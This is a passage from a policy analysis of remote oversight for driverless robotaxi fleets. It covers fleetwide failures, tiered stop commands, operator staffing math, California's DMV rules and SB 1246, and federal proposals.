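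That is a worthwhile trade-off if half a fleet is much easier to rescue than a whole one. Twenty operators could deal with 500 stopped cars in 25 minutes, instead of the 50 minutes needed for all 1,000, and the other 500 would not be blocking the streets.

Two versions from one company will rarely be independent, though, because they are likely to share training data, maps, sensors and engineers. If half of each version's serious defects also exist in the other, the chance of a whole-fleet stop is still about 1 percent a year. Waymo's recalls are some evidence of this overlap. The school-bus recall covered only the fifth-generation system, but the flooding recall covered the fifth and sixth. If AutoSpies is right, both November recalls also covered both generations.

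Keeping two versions has drawbacks beyond the second set of tests. Each version collects miles at half the rate, so rare faults take twice as long to appear. Operators have to know which version they are helping, since the two may propose different plans on the same street. If a company finds a defect in one version, it may have to leave that version in use for a while if the other cannot drive everywhere. A less burdensome arrangement is to leave a tenth of the fleet on the old version for a few extra weeks after each release. Those cars would keep some service running in a mass failure and give engineers a baseline for judging the new version.

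### Stopping every robot at once

When a defect is dangerous and nobody yet understands it, the company may want to stop the whole fleet. But stopping hundreds of cars wherever they happen to be would recreate the Wuhan stoppage.

A rough calculation shows when an immediate stop makes sense. Suppose 1,600 cars are on the road, averaging 15 miles an hour. If they take half an hour to find somewhere safe to park, they drive another 12,000 miles. With a defect that causes one serious crash per million miles, that means 0.012 expected serious crashes. If the cars instead stop in their lanes, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious crash, the expected number is 0.16. Letting them park is about 13 times safer. Under these assumptions, an immediate stop is safer only if the defect causes more than one serious crash per 75,000 miles.

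These probabilities are invented, and a company would not know the real ones during an incident. But most of the defects in the recalls were far too rare to justify stopping in traffic. A better command would have several levels: accept no new passengers, avoid certain roads, finish the trip and park, park at the nearest safe place, and stop now. The company could also limit the command to one city or software version. With the school-bus fault, for instance, it could have withdrawn only the cars running the August release, although by late September that was probably most of the fleet.

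A command that can stop every car is dangerous if the wrong person sends it or an operator mistypes it. The higher levels should need approval from two people, and the cars should check that the order comes from the company. For anything short of an emergency, the system could send the order to ten cars first and wait a minute to check where they stop.

The stop function also needs to be separate from the driving policy, because a bad update could otherwise disable both. A small independent program can brake a car to a standstill, but finding a free space and parking in it requires much of the software that may be faulty. One option is to keep the previous version loaded as a backup used only to park the car. The company would have to keep testing that version on current streets for as long as it served as the backup.

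## What laws require of remote oversight

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, as the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey pointed out in March 2026. The detailed rules come from states, and California changed its rules twice that year. On April 28, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless vehicles, updated its regulations (text in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*). On September 30, the governor signed Senate Bill 1246, which takes effect on July 1, 2028 (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246*, 2026).

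Senator Dave Cortese wrote the bill, and SEIU California, a labour union, sponsored it. Legislators removed or softened most of its strictest requirements before passing it. The table compares the final act with the March version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) summarises.

| Subject | Bill in March 2026 | Act from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators per robotaxi | At least one for every three | No ratio |
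| Location and licence | In the US with a California licence, for all remote staff and field crews | In the US with a licence valid in California, for remote drivers only |
| Field crews | On the scene within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch, with the DMV to set guidelines on arrival times |
| Cars blocking a lane | Gone within 5 minutes, or 30 if a crew has to come | Penalty if a car obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a crew |
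| Published figures | Monthly count of incidents in which staff had to take control | Quarterly summaries of crews' response times and companies' responses to incidents |

### Who can be an operator

The DMV's testing rules are much stricter for remote drivers than for remote assistants, who only give advice. A remote driver needs a DMV permit, three years with a valid licence and a nearly clean driving record. A remote assistant needs a valid licence, plus training and certification for each type of request.

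The California DMV confirmed to the Assembly Transportation Committee that the licence remote agents must hold can be foreign (*Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Waymo's agents in the Philippines therefore qualify with their local licences. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that overseas agents make up half of Waymo's remote assistance staff, and that no other company it questioned uses any. The office objects that a foreign licence does not prove that someone knows American road rules.

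The 2028 act will require remote drivers, but not assistants, to be in the United States. This is narrower than the act's opening findings, where the legislature declared that people who give vehicles "remote input" must be in the country to reduce delay. The narrower requirement fits the evidence better, since delay matters far more for driving than for advice. Knowledge of local law is a stronger reason to regulate assistants. But the agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan, so requiring assistants to be in the country would not prevent such mistakes. Testing them on school buses, hand signals and emergency scenes would address the problem more directly.

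The rules on fatigue have a similar gap. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must follow the trucking limit of 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working period. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, remote drivers of other vehicles have no such limit. Companies must also tell the DMV how they will reduce fatigue among remote drivers, but the testing rules don't require this for remote assistants. Neither requirement would cover Aurora's 12-hour shifts in California, because its operators only advise.

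### How many operators and how fast

A company testing driverless cars has to describe to the DMV how it assigns requests and how it determines the number of agents it needs at a given time. The DMV does not set a number of robots per operator, and the rule sets no standard for judging the number the company arrives at.

Cortese's California bill originally required one operator for every three robotaxis, which would have greatly changed the business. A later Senate version loosened the ratio to one to five, and the final act sets no ratio. In the example fleet of 1,000 cars that each make one 60-second request an hour, 24 operators are enough to keep waits very short, while the original ratio would have required 334.

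| Rule | Operators on duty | Share of time busy | Time to help all 1,000 cars at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for ordinary requests | 24 | 69% | 42 minutes |
| One to five | 200 | 8% | 5 minutes |
| One to three | 334 | 5% | 3 minutes |

The strict ratios would work well in a blackout, since even one operator for every five cars is more than twice what this fleet needs when requests rise fivefold. But at $30 an hour, going from 24 operators to 334 would add about $81 million a year, or $81,000 per car. The operators would also be idle 95 percent of the time, and the research on vigilance gives good reason to avoid that. And a fixed ratio requires the same staff for a car that needs help once a week as for one that needs it every ten minutes.

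The final act instead requires enough staff to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents" for which a remote operator's support is requested. This kind of rule is better because it limits the wait itself, but the act does not define "immediately". No practical staffing level eliminates waits. With 30 operators, about two of the example fleet's 1,000 requests an hour would still have to wait. A workable standard would require operators to answer a given share of requests within a given time, such as 99 percent within 30 seconds, and would set a separate limit for surges.

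California is more precise about calls from police, firefighters and dispatchers. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer their emergency line within 30 seconds, and officials beside a car must be able to reach someone through its intercom just as quickly. The statute requires the person who answers the phone to have "situational awareness of all autonomous vehicles on public roads". Nobody can have situational awareness of hundreds of cars in the sense that researchers use the term. The DMV's version is more realistic because it refers only to "the autonomous vehicle".

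Because a quick answer may not get the car moved, the bill's first version required a crew on the scene within 10 minutes. Companies replied that some stretches of California highway have more than 60 miles between exits, and that an average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes. Those are good objections to a single statewide limit. The DMV now has until July 2028 to write guidelines that account for location, traffic and the type of incident.

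### When the connection fails

For driverless testing, the DMV requires a backup communications network and continuous monitoring of the link to each car. Companies must report their average and maximum delays, explain how they tested that operations are robust at those delays, and describe what the car does if the connection weakens or fails. The reports give the DMV worst-case delays, which several companies did not give Markey's office, but the rules set no limit on delay.

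They also don't specify where a disconnected car should stop, which, after Wuhan, seems the most important detail to settle. The DMV's definition of a minimal risk condition requires only a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. A car might meet that definition by stopping in the middle of an elevated road or by driving on to the next exit and parking.

The 2028 act also requires companies to secure enough network capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that might run at once. Each company estimates that number through its own hazard analysis and planning, so a company that never considers a citywide blackout could reserve too little. The act also excuses companies from answering immediately when a wider telecommunications failure outside their control cuts off a car. This exemption is reasonable, but if an earthquake caused such a failure, safety would depend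 on what the cars do by themselves, which the act does not address.

### What companies have to report

Until 2026, companies testing autonomous vehicles in California had to report disengagements, when the automated system or a test driver switched off autonomous mode for safety. The new rules replace disengagement reports with others, including reports of immobilizations, which are stops in an active traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or drives it away, in person or remotely.

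Under the new definition, a stop does not count if an operator frees the car with advice. Waymo's cars eventually drove on after more than 96 percent of their long stops in the San Francisco blackout, so Waymo would report only about 4 percent of them. Those reports would be useful because they must include the length of each stop, the attempts to move the car and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But they would contain almost no information about how often remote assistance worked or how long the other cars waited for it.

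The March version of SB 1246 came closer to filling this gap. It required companies to publish monthly counts of incidents in which remote or field staff exercised control, and it required records on staffing and assignments. The final act requires records of how companies respond to emergencies, obstructions and officials' requests, so California will publish better information about failures on the street. It does not require a count of the requests that cars make, which all seven companies withheld from Markey and can continue to keep secret.

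### Ordering cars out of an area

An emergency official in California can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" identifying a place that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. From 2028, it must also confirm receipt to the official within two minutes.

The deadline applies to when the company sends the instruction, not when the car leaves the area. The California DMV reworded its definition to make this clear, after comments that its draft went beyond the statute. The distinction makes sense because a company can control when it sends an instruction but not whether traffic lets a car out. Even on a clear road, a car half a mile inside the area needs three minutes to leave at 10 miles per hour. A car that is waiting for an operator may be unable to leave, and a disconnected car won't receive the instruction.

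These messages suit a fire or a police standoff on a few streets. In a blackout across a third of a city, ordering every car to leave could send hundreds of them through junctions with no working traffic lights, where each might need remote help. Officials would do better to order cars outside the area to avoid it and cars inside to park nearby, but the law provides only for orders to leave or avoid a place.

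The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet for longer. Before 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars repeatedly blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet. It can now order such a cut, limit cars to certain hours, roads or weather, or require a person on board. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can impose these restrictions immediately. When a software fault affects the whole fleet, the department can, for example, take the cars off freeways without shutting down the service.

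After the Wuhan stoppage, China temporarily halted new permits, which kept fleets from growing but did not affect cars already on the road.

### Rules for many cars failing together

Most of these requirements treat each vehicle separately. A licensed operator, a working intercom and an answer within 30 seconds help when one car is stuck, but they don't ensure that the company can handle 400 stuck cars at once. California police can issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty and records only that car's mistake, even if every car runs the same faulty software.

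SB 1246 sets rules for fleetwide failures, which it defines as failures that arise from shared software, communications, navigation or another shared operational system and that stop "a substantial number" of a company's cars in one area or make them unsafe. If the failure could create a traffic hazard or impede emergency crews, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the affected cars are and what state they are in. If remote staff cannot recover the cars, the company must send crews to them.

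The Wuhan stoppage would clearly fit this definition if a lost connection or a mistaken command caused it. The San Francisco stoppage is harder to classify because the power cut came from outside Waymo, but the cars stopped because the company's shared system for answering requests fell behind. A company could argue that the failure began with the traffic lights and so was not fleetwide in the legal sense. A definition based on the number of stopped cars, whatever the cause, would avoid this dispute.

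The act's penalties are small compared with the cost of preparing for a blackout. A court can fine a company up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a crew. The reserve operators that the example fleet needs would cost about $15 million a year, equal to 1,500 maximum fines. The 30-minute allowance is also generous. On the evening of the San Francisco blackout, city staff asked Waymo to move a car and 27 minutes later were still asking when a crew would arrive, a delay within the allowance.

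The DMV's rules require immobilization reports to note whether several of a company's cars stopped at the same time. The department had previously learned of such events through social media and the news. Neither the rules for driverless testing nor the act specifically requires a staged rollout or a test of how the fleet behaves when operators stop answering.

### Federal proposals

At the end of March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote assistance. His request was more moderate in tone than his report. Markey (2026) wrote that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but can introduce new risks without proper oversight.

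Senator Edward Markey also promised a bill that would set standards for remote operators' location and qualifications, for the delay between car and operator, and for reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He was still working on it at the time. A separate bill, the AV Safety Data Act, which his office had announced in January, would make companies report unplanned stoppages, miles driven and certain injuries to NHTSA. If "unplanned stoppages" included cars that later drove on, those reports would cover far more of the stoppages during the San Francisco blackout than California's immobilization reports do.

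Other members of Congress want to limit what states can do. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would override state and local laws on driverless vehicles, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Smart Cities Dive describes a draft that would bar states from regulating any vehicle whose maker has sent NHTSA a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Similar bills failed in 2017, 2020 and 2021. If such a bill passed before July 2028, it could override California's act before the act took effect. A national standard would spare companies from following fifty sets of rules, but there is currently no federal standard for remote assistance to replace the state ones.

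### Should remote operations be regulated?

Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman want regulators to oversee remote operations and make companies prove that they are ready for emergencies. Senator Dave Cortese argued in his office's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that first responders need "a direct line to someone who can act, not a corporate voicemail."

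The companies reply that the vehicle drives itself, so a late or missing answer should not make it unsafe. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with reality or created a risk. On this view, remote assistance is closer to customer support than to driving, and strict rules for it add cost without preventing crashes. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objects that an early version of the bill imposed the same requirements on assistants as on remote drivers, though their jobs are very different. If driverless cars crash less often than people do, rules that keep them off the road could also lead to more deaths.

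Some of the bill's supporters overstated their case. Cortese's office said about 1,500 cars stalled in the blackout, and the Senate committee's analysis put the number in the thousands, but only 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at any point that day. SEIU California represents workers, and the act's findings mention the loss of transport jobs, so safety was not the only motive for requiring more staff. The companies have an equally clear interest in employing few operators and keeping their request rates private.

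The companies are probably right about the usual case, in which one car stops and waits. Their argument is weaker when the car relies on information from the operator, as it did in Austin, or when hundreds of cars stop at once. In San Francisco, the cars could be safe for the people inside them and still delay an ambulance by 40 minutes. Markey's office points out that pulling over after losing contact works only if the car can reach a safe place without help.

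The two sides might agree on a rule that sets a performance standard and lets each company decide its own staffing. A regulator could require each company to rehearse a lost connection and meet a standard for how quickly its cars clear the traffic lanes. A company could pass with very few operators if its cars don't need a prompt answer from one. If its cars blocked the street, it would have to hire more people, improve the software or run a smaller fleet.
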